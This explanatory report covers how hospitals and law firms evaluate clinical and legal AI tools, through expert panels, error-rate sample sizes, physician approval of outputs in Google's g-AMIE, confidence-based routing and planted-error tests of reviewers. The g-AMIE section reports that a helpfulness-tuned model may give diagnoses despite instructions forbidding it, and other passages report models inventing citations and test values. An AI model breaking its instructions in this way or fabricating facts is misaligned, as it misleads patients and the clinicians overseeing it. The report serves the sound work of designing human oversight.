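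Two experts should rate each answer separately. If only one does, the hospital can't tell whether a poor rating reflects a dangerous answer or an unusually strict reviewer. In the formal evaluation, reviewers identified major safety concerns in 37 of the 1,469 AI Consult records (2.5%), and one reviewer flagged 10 of those 37. If the 30 reviewers each rated the same number of records, that reviewer found a major concern in about one record in five, and the others in about one in fifty. Without those 10, the rate would be 1.8%, so if the limit had been 2%, one person could have decided whether the tool passed.

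The percentage of matching ratings can make agreement look better than it is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, two audiologists agreed on whether there was a critical error in 44 of 50 answers, or 88%. Most answers had none, so the two would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa was therefore only 0.59.

### Mistakes and defensible differences

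Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied. In each case, physicians (usually two) judged whether an answer met one criterion. Differences in overall strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate. Replacing the strictest reviewers would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement on that test, but a single outlier can matter a great deal when a panel is counting rare, serious errors, as the AI Consult evaluation shows.

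Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A team can fix these problems, for example by supplying a missing kidney test or rewriting a vague question, but they explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish disagreements in which one person has made a mistake from those in which both opinions are defensible. If two reviewers disagree about whether a note includes the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them is wrong, but they can reasonably differ about whether the note is complete enough. Similarly, whether a guideline contains the stated dose is a matter of fact, but whether an answer should also mention a rare side effect may be a matter of judgement.

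Experts can disagree widely even when they review the same material. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but reached only slight to fair agreement (by the usual convention, a kappa of no more than 0.40) on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The AI auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's opinion counted as correct.

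Some disagreements between experts come from the instructions. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cancer treatment cases. One matched the benchmark's labels in every case and the other in 34. Clinical information was missing in seven of the 16 disputed cases, and the study suggests that one oncologist may have followed the written definitions strictly while the other relied on preferred practice. Neither necessarily made a medical mistake, so the hospital would have to clarify its rubric before counting such cases as errors.

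Other disagreements would remain under any rubric. Chandak and colleagues asked 25 physicians to choose between the two options in each of their 50 dilemmas, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. If a panel settled such a case by majority vote, a model that chose the minority option would be marked wrong because of a difference in values.

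A panel can deal with these differences by asking both reviewers for their reasons and the passage they relied on. If they disagree about what a source says, a third expert should read it and settle the point. If they agree on the facts but weigh the risks differently, the panel should keep both ratings and calculate the result each way. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend always keeping the original ratings, so that others can see how much the discussion changed. They also recommend checking a random sample of cases on which a judge and clinicians agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. The same check makes sense when two human reviewers agree.

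### Setting the standard and the sample size

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that finds four serious errors can decide that four is acceptable, or reclassify two of them as moderate.

The standard also has to cover unusable answers. When physicians graded 48 model responses for *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on throat cancer care, the researchers excluded 17 that were too badly cut off to judge. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how well an AI judge agrees with physicians, but in a release test an answer that badly cut off should count as a failure, because a doctor couldn't use it.

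A hospital also chooses whether to compare the model with perfect performance or with existing practice. The AI Consult reviewers found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before asking for advice, and harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the tool's responses. A hospital that chooses its comparison after seeing the results can make them look good or bad.

The number of answers to review depends on how rare serious errors must be. Suppose the panel reviews 300 random answers and finds no serious error. If the true rate were 1%, each answer would have a 99% chance of being free of serious error, and the chance of 300 such answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates would make a clean sample even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit. For n clean answers, the limit p satisfies

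(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Random answers reviewed, with no serious error | 95% upper limit | Serious errors a week at that limit, with 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A sample of 300 answers with no serious errors is still compatible with up to 100 serious errors a week. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%, the panel needs about 3,000 clean answers. If each answer is rated twice, at the roughly $9 per answer that the Rwandan reviewers received, the panel's fees would come to about $55,000.

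A hospital that demanded zero errors would also reject many good products. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still make at least one serious error in 3,000 answers about 78% of the time. The hospital could allow one error and keep the 0.1% limit, but the panel would then need about 4,700 answers.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a benchmark's answer key. Three resident physicians checked 100 random items and judged 96 answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. The researchers estimated that fewer than 5% of the answers in the whole benchmark were clearly wrong, which is about the upper confidence limit for one error in 100. If the three uncertain answers were also wrong, the limit would be about 9%.

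These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Agweyu and colleagues needed about 750 independent cases to measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, but they doubled the number to allow for similarities between cases. With the same allowance, 300 clean answers count as 150, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 2%.

The calculations also assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 70%, finding none in 300 answers puts the upper limit on the rate of serious errors at about 1.4%, even when the answers are independent.

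### Looking for rare errors

Random samples contain few unusual cases. If 1% of the hospital's questions concern patients on dialysis, a random sample of 300 would contain about three such questions, too few to show whether the model handles dialysis safely. The panel could add an enriched sample, which deliberately includes many high-risk cases, by drawing another 300 questions, all about dialysis.

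If the random sample had no serious errors and the dialysis sample had 15, pooling them would give 15 errors in 600 answers, or 2.5%, which describes neither group. The rate for dialysis questions would be 5%, or about five serious errors a week, since only 100 of the hospital's 10,000 weekly questions concern dialysis. With separate results, the hospital would see that it could block dialysis questions while it considers releasing the model for the rest.

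Enriched samples can also include recent or obscure sources, answers with citations that software couldn't find, and questions with false premises. *NPCBench* included responses on which AI judges disagreed or safety was at stake in one physician audit, which drew only partly on such responses. It analysed this audit separately from a broader one. The results of such tests can look alarming out of context. The *MedMisBench* panel found serious potential harm in 38.2% of the cases it reviewed for harm, but the researchers had planted false medical claims in the questions to mislead the models.

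### What panels found in released products

Penda Health introduced AI Consult in February 2024 and advertised for reviewers in January 2025, so the panel could not have helped decide whether to release the tool. The panel found hallucinations, which Agweyu and colleagues defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate content, in 50 responses (3.4%). Of these, 14 involved misread drug names or abbreviations. In one, the tool interpreted "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Such mistakes occurred in about 1% of responses, so a panel reviewing 300 answers before release would probably have seen about three and could have asked for a list of local abbreviations.

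The panel judged 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations to be major concerns and 78 minor. A later audit of the major ones found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, OpenAI had physicians test it in their daily work. They rated 99.6% of responses across 6,924 conversations safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. At that rate, about 40 of every 10,000 responses would be unsafe or inaccurate, but the figure doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones. The physicians were OpenAI's own advisers and presumably knew which product they were using. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI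 says that physicians have also reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that it turns their feedback into criteria for assessing its models, which can improve a product but isn't an independent test.

The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of tasks for clinicians, while physicians who wrote their own answers scored 43.7. The product's two results are compatible because they measure different things. HealthBench Professional scores answers against detailed criteria, and *MDIA* (2026) notes that its 525 cases came from 15,079 conversations. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 59.0 therefore doesn't mean that 41% of ordinary answers are wrong.

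OpenAI also tested citations on 355 examples. Three physicians independently listed the sources an answer should cite, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did. This result shows that the model was good at finding the expected literature, but not that the sources supported each claim. Reviewers would have to read the sources to check that.

Comparable accounts from legal suppliers are hard to find. Magesh and colleagues found no clear published evidence for the suppliers' accuracy claims, and the Vals AI tests covered products already on sale. A law firm can ask a supplier for its panel's rubric, the reviewers' qualifications and the original ratings, but it may have to run its own panel instead.

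## Requiring an expert to approve each output

A release gate takes a fixed amount of expert time, but the time needed to approve outputs grows with the number of questions. Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital in the earlier example needs two minutes to check an answer. Rating 300 answers twice before release would take 20 hours. Approving all 10,000 weekly answers would take about 333 hours a week, the work of nine full-time pharmacists, for as long as the hospital uses the model. If the pharmacists also open the sources and need six minutes per answer, the hospital would need about 27 of them.

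A pharmacist who must approve each output sees the same answer that a doctor is about to act on. Approval also covers rare questions that the panel's sample missed and any change in the model after release. However, most of the effort goes into answers with nothing seriously wrong. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system made no critical errors in 97 of 98 answers to realistic primary care questions. At that rate, an expert would read about 100 answers for each one with a critical error, and would find it hard to stay alert.

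### How g-AMIE leaves advice to a physician

Google has tested this arrangement on AMIE, its experimental system for medical interviews. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". It questions patients by text chat but may not offer diagnoses or recommend tests, treatment or lifestyle changes for individual patients. A physician must authorise any such advice and remains accountable for it.

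Three programs based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model divide the work. The first interviews the patient, asks further questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and gives the patient a summary to correct. The second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice, up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may give one despite its instructions. The third writes a medical note with the patient's account, any measurements, the possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

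A physician then opens the case on a screen that the researchers designed with ten doctors. It shows the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan before the physician decides. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview.

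### The test with simulated patients

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, performing each one once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). The 20 early-career physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants followed the same ban on advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed all the cases on the new screen. Then 19 independent physicians rated the results.

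Stutz and Harris (2025) report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the actors, reviewing physicians and raters did not know who had conducted each interview. Some reviewers may have guessed, since g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
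| Interview kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, according to an AI judge | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Raters judged the overall result poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

g-AMIE did best on most measures, but the reviewers still changed a lot. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan in 50% of g-AMIE's cases, and the message to the patient in 36.7%. They often added tests or more urgent care, and they shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

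These edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The independent raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. Yet reviewers sent 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of a supplier that offers a high acceptance rate as evidence of quality.

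Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they may have imagined a different clinic from the one the raters had in mind. g-AMIE's diagnoses were also better to begin with, so edits had less room to improve them. Reviewers did better with invented details. g-AMIE's notes misstated the interview about as often as the clinicians' notes did, and the reviewers consistently corrected these errors. They could compare each note directly with the transcript beside it. The equivalent check would take much longer for a pharmacist who has only a reference to a guideline and not its text.

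### How much time approval saved

Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text did in an earlier Google study. If a consultation takes ten minutes, the review takes six, so a physician can handle ten patients an hour instead of six. This helps, but physicians' time still limits how many patients the system can serve.

The saving is also uncertain because the two times come from different studies, and a spoken consultation might be quicker than a typed one. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews, seven reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were adapting the text for patients, colleagues and billing staff at once.

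The comparison between g-AMIE and the clinicians is weaker than it may appear from the table. Physicians learn to test possible diagnoses as they ask questions, and they are used to telling patients what they think. The ban on advice may have disrupted their reasoning, and they had no training in working under it. Vedadi and colleagues therefore say the results don't show how well these clinicians perform in normal practice. The study also had no group of physicians conducting ordinary consultations.

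Actors with scripted conditions can't fully represent real patients, and the 60 scenarios don't reflect the mix of cases in a clinic. Only one rater judged whether each interview contained advice, although three raters had agreed just 80% of the time on earlier conversations. The study did not test citations to published sources, so it gives no estimate of how many fabricated or unsupported citations a reviewer would catch.

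### Trials with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses without a physician approving its output first. Instead, a physician watched every conversation live, could stop it if there was a risk of harm, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors.

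The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. They commented in three cases, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was upcoming. By the calculation used earlier for expert panels, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, given no stops in 100. Live supervision also takes up a physician for the whole conversation, so it suits a first trial better than routine use.

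The clinic also sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%), clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either one. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, and staff had to email the transcripts. The appointments went ahead anyway, but the missed reading mattered less here because the clinician still saw the patient, in person or remotely. If that reading had been the only check, more than a quarter of these cases would have gone unchecked.

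The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. It also excluded pregnant patients and cases involving mental health problems, and patients needed a computer to take part. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger trial with the company Included Health, and Google has since launched the trial. Assigning patients at random would let researchers compare care with and without the system.

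### Approving drafts in a working hospital

A public hospital already uses a form of output approval. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that drafts the parts of inpatient notes that require reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan. Clinicians choose which parts the model drafts, and they accept or edit each result before saving it to the hospital's record system. The model has been in use for more than six months, and the system produces thousands of notes a day.

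In this arrangement, unlike g-AMIE's, the clinician who approves the draft is presumably also treating the patient. The review is that clinician's own check as a user, and it also serves as output approval for colleagues who later rely on the record. Knowing the patient helps a treating clinician review the draft, but they have to fit the review in among other work.

Nagar and colleagues don't report how often clinicians edit the drafts or how long they spend on them. At two minutes a note, reviewing 2,000 notes a day would take clinicians about 67 hours in total. The hospital's experience shows that an approval step can fit into routine work at this volume, but it doesn't show how carefully clinicians review the drafts.

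Separate tests of the model on old patient records suggest which errors reviewers have to look for. One physician, reviewing 14 cases, found that the model had described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patient was a woman in her seventies. The model also made up blood test values that reversed a diagnosis, and an interaction between an antibiotic and a cholesterol drug that is not clinically established. A treating clinician would probably notice the wrong age and sex at once, but might have to look up the drug interaction.

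The model's answers in these tests averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. An answer of 8,300 characters is roughly 1,300 words, which a clinician would need about five minutes to read before checking anything. Some of the physicians valued the thoroughness, while others wanted the main point first.

### Designing the approval step

The reviewer needs the evidence on the same screen as the draft. The ten doctors who helped design g-AMIE's screen all wanted access to the transcript. To check an answer about a drug, a reviewer needs the passage from the guideline, with enough surrounding text to show any exceptions. A lawyer approving a memo would need the passage from the judgment and a warning if a later court has overruled it. Reviewers also need to know the setting, because the right advice in an emergency department may be wrong in a family doctor's office.

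Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the reasons for the proposed diagnoses. A product could avoid this editing by showing reviewers the reasons but leaving them out of the final version.

The software also needs a default for when no expert has responded. The safest is to hold the answer until an expert approves it, as g-AMIE does. If the software instead releases an answer when nobody objects in time, answers could go out unreviewed on a busy night. But holding an answer can also cause harm if a ward doctor needs a dose urgently, so the hospital needs a quick alternative, such as a phone call to the pharmacist on duty.

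Even when the software holds every answer until an expert approves it, having a draft makes approval the easiest choice. g-AMIE's reviewers could only send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Several wanted to phone the patient, order a test or arrange emergency care, and Vedadi and colleagues think reviewers might have decided differently with more options. A pharmacist should likewise be able to send back one doubtful claim without rejecting the whole answer. The software could also require the pharmacist to open the cited passage before approving, though the pharmacist might still not read it.

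Time limits for review have to match the work involved. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, which assigns every conversation to a general practitioner who must rate each reply within 15 minutes. The practitioner can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and reviews the whole transcript at the end. The limit keeps patients from waiting, but it requires enough doctors on duty at the busiest times. A hospital should time its pharmacists as they check a trial set of answers and their sources before deciding how many answers each can approve in an hour.

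### Choosing cases when experts can't review them all

A hospital that can't employ 27 pharmacists could ask a smaller team to approve some of the answers. Only the doctor would check the rest, so it matters which answers the pharmacists see.

One way to choose which outputs an expert reviews is by what is at stake. At K Health, an American online clinic, a chatbot interviews patients and suggests treatments, but a physician reviews every prescription before the clinic issues it. The hospital could similarly send every answer that contains a dose to a pharmacist. Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from Mo altogether. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, instead passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

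Many systems instead use the model's own confidence to choose which answers an expert reviews. The developer either asks the model how sure it is or uses the probabilities it computes, and sends answers below a threshold to an expert. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives figures for a small model that got 89 of 1,218 test questions wrong (7.3%). If experts reviewed the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence, they would have the chance to correct 64 of the errors (72%). The remaining 975 answers would go out without review, and 25 of them (2.6%) would be wrong.

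The confidence a chatbot states in words can be a much worse guide. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that interpret brain scans, cites audits in which models gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 82% to 97%. If experts reviewed only answers with a stated confidence below 80%, they would not see a typical wrong answer.

Confidence estimates fail in this way because the same model produces both the estimate and the answer. They work best when the model has several similarly likely answers, such as possible volume numbers for a journal. If the model has learned something false, or its search has returned an overruled case, it may assign a high probability only to the wrong answer. The recurring 45-year-old man may be an example, since Nagar and colleagues suspect that the underlying model had memorised his case.

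A model's confidence may also cover only part of what matters. In the earlier appeal-deadline example, a model could correctly assign high confidence to the 30-day rule and still omit the 60-day exception. Some answers would be wrong even if confidence were perfectly calibrated. If the hospital released 8,000 answers a week without review, each with a 95% chance of being right, about 400 would be wrong.

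Passing a case to an expert can also affect the expert's judgement. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without a model. The hospital should therefore test how its pharmacists perform on the cases it sends them, including how the wording of the referral affects their performance.

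A better rule combines confidence with other signals. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) proposes one for a system that suggests diagnoses from patient records in several languages. It sends a case to a person if any of these conditions holds:

- the model's confidence is below a threshold;
- the symptoms in the record don't clearly support the diagnosis;
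- the language of the record makes an error more likely.

For drug questions, the hospital could check whether the cited passage supports the answer, and replace the language condition with a list of high-risk drugs and patients. A confident answer without supporting evidence would then still reach an expert. The evidence check will miss some errors, because AI judges often overlook omissions. The pharmacists should therefore also review a random sample of the answers that meet none of the conditions for expert review. If they find 6 errors in 300 such answers, the hospital can estimate that about 2% of the answers it releases without review are wrong, and decide whether to send more of them to an expert.

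## Testing whether expert reviewers catch the errors

The hospital's estimate of how many errors get past review depends on how many its pharmacists notice. It can measure the share they catch by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many each pharmacist stops.

### Planting errors in the queue

To build the test, the hospital takes answers its experts have confirmed as sound and puts one error into each. It might replace a real guideline with an invented one, cite a real trial for a claim it doesn't support, or delete the lower dose for patients with kidney disease. It then mixes the altered answers with ordinary ones and records how each pharmacist responds, including any false warnings about sound answers.

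The hospital needs separate results for each type of error. A pharmacist who catches every invented guideline but no missing exceptions could score well on average and still miss the errors most likely to hurt someone. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, suggests that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot because they have to notice what is absent.

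Pharmacists should also say what is wrong with each answer they reject. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which an AI judge and clinicians rarely named the same omission, even when they agreed that an answer was incomplete. A pharmacist who rejects an answer for another reason hasn't found the planted error, and may approve the answer once someone fixes the other problem.

Planted errors can be too easy to spot, like the invented law reports in the legal benchmark described earlier. It is better to use errors that the expert panel found before release. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who see an error in every three answers will probably look harder than usual. In a queue of 10,000 answers a week, 100 planted errors would make up 1%. The pharmacists should know that they are being tested this way, but not which answers are planted, and the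 software must stop every planted answer from reaching a ward, even if a pharmacist approves it.

If the pharmacists catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true recall is probably between 61% and 79%. If only 20 of the errors are omissions and the pharmacists catch 14 of them, the range for omissions is roughly 50% to 90%. The hospital may therefore need several weeks of testing before it can compare types of error, and longer to compare individual pharmacists.

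Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess a paper before publication. In an older experiment, researchers added nine major errors to each of three reports of clinical trials and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them assessed each paper and found on average about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors, or around 30%. Individual results varied widely. The experiment shows that a journal can't assume its reviewers find most serious errors. It doesn't establish how well experts check citations, because the added errors were in the trials and how the papers reported them.

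### What scientific review lets through

The largest study of invented references that got past reviewers looked for errors that nobody had planted. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for journal review).

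Software searched two large research catalogues for each title, filtered out non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the titles still unmatched. Some real papers still had no match, for example because the software had misread the title. The share of references without a match stayed fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over the earlier level as invented, which lets them estimate the number of invented references without identifying them.

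In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the matching was lenient and the software accepted a title if several papers had already cited it.

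Zhao and colleagues then examined how many invented references reviewers had stopped. They found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators as in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, they also checked the versions published in journals, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. Authors may have removed some of the other 14.7% while rewriting a passage, so reviewers and editors probably caught fewer than that 14.7%.

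Nobody had assigned these moderators and peer reviewers to check references. Moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for the site, and peer reviewers mostly assess its methods and argument. The two percentages therefore apply only to existing review, and a release gate that requires reviewers to open every source could do much better. Even so, the percentages show that a supplier can't offer ordinary expert review as evidence that someone has checked the references.

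A survey cited by Rao and colleagues supports this explanation. It found that 77% of reviewers did not thoroughly check references. Although 87% of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, 42% copied reference details without checking them. An organisation that asks its staff whether they check citations may therefore get a much more favourable result than it would from a planted-error test.

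Expertise in the general field may not help much either. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found that the number of papers with invented references at leading language technology conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. They argue that only a reviewer who knows the cited work closely is likely to notice an invented reference by reading, but that simple software can find one by searching for the title. A journal's standing is also a weak guide to its rate of invented references. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and the highest in the bottom tenth, but no clear pattern among the rest.

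Even a reviewer who looks up a reference can be misled. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for publications that do not exist. Reviewers should therefore open the source itself, and a planted-error test could include a fake reference that has such an entry.

### How wrong advice changes an expert's judgement

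A reviewer in an approval step starts from the model's answer, and automation bias can make a wrong answer harder to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

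| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists did little more than half as well when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right. Correct suggestions may have improved their ratings and so widened the gap, in which case the table probably overstates the harm compared with working alone. The product was also fictional, and few real ones would be wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have affected how the radiologists treated later ones, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A pharmacist whose first month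 with a model goes well could be influenced in the same way.

Language models have a similar effect on doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

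The group whose advice included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 18.3 percentage points (interval 10.0 to 26.6). These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered accuracy on the other three by about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read a faulty recommendation may be even larger.

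Other studies found much weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%, the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Unlike a planted-error test, it therefore doesn't measure how often experts resist bad advice.

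Judges may even pay too little attention to automated advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of software that estimates the risk a defendant poses. A field trial with 1,891 participants or cases found no effect, and the review found no sign that judges used the software as a shortcut. But a risk score is only one part of a decision that the judge must still reason through. A pharmacist can approve a finished answer without reasoning about it, so the medical trials are probably a better guide to what happens when experts approve a model's output.

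### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations are supposed to protect against automation bias, because the reviewer can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when physicians check citations. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers, and gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

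Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. The table breaks down their decisions by whether they thought the sources supported CORA.

| Starting point | What the physician did | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopted the correct answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
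| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a source seemed to back a wrong answer, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is a serious problem for any review that relies on experts opening the sources, because these physicians had opened them. A citation that looks relevant but does not support the answer may be more persuasive than no citation.

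But the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive-looking sources at random. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to change their minds. The physicians also had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they were probably better protected than a pharmacist, who sees the model's answer straight away.

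Trusting the sources was reasonable on average. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated its sources found that they supported the answer, and 65.8% otherwise. Because some well-supported answers were still wrong, reviewers also need to check details such as which patients the source excludes and whether a later guideline has replaced it. The hospital can test whether they do this by planting answers that cite a genuine, relevant guideline for the wrong group of patients.

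### Comparable trials in law

No published trial appears to have given practising lawyers AI answers with planted citation errors and counted how many they caught. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that research on legal AI is appearing slowly and that the studies measure different things, from invented content to people's preferences between answers. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial with law students, found that two AI tools improved the quality of legal work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students in which AI helped them combine source material. When the students used it to revise their memos, weaker drafts often improved but some of the stronger ones got worse. The students whose memos got worse may have accepted changes they should have rejected, but the study didn't plant errors to test this.

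The closest experiment concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, began by auditing 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted such a judgment. Three law students assessed each requirement using detailed guidelines, and the researchers used the majority opinion. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

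The court's research attorneys spend an estimated four minutes on a case, while the students spent an average of 14. An organisation that gives its reviewers unlimited time in a planted-error test will therefore overestimate what they catch on an ordinary day. An organisation can also use the audit's method to test reviewers without planting errors, by having a second team re-examine a random sample of what they approved. This is slower than planting errors, and the second team will miss some too. Before the majority vote, the students agreed only moderately on two of the requirements.

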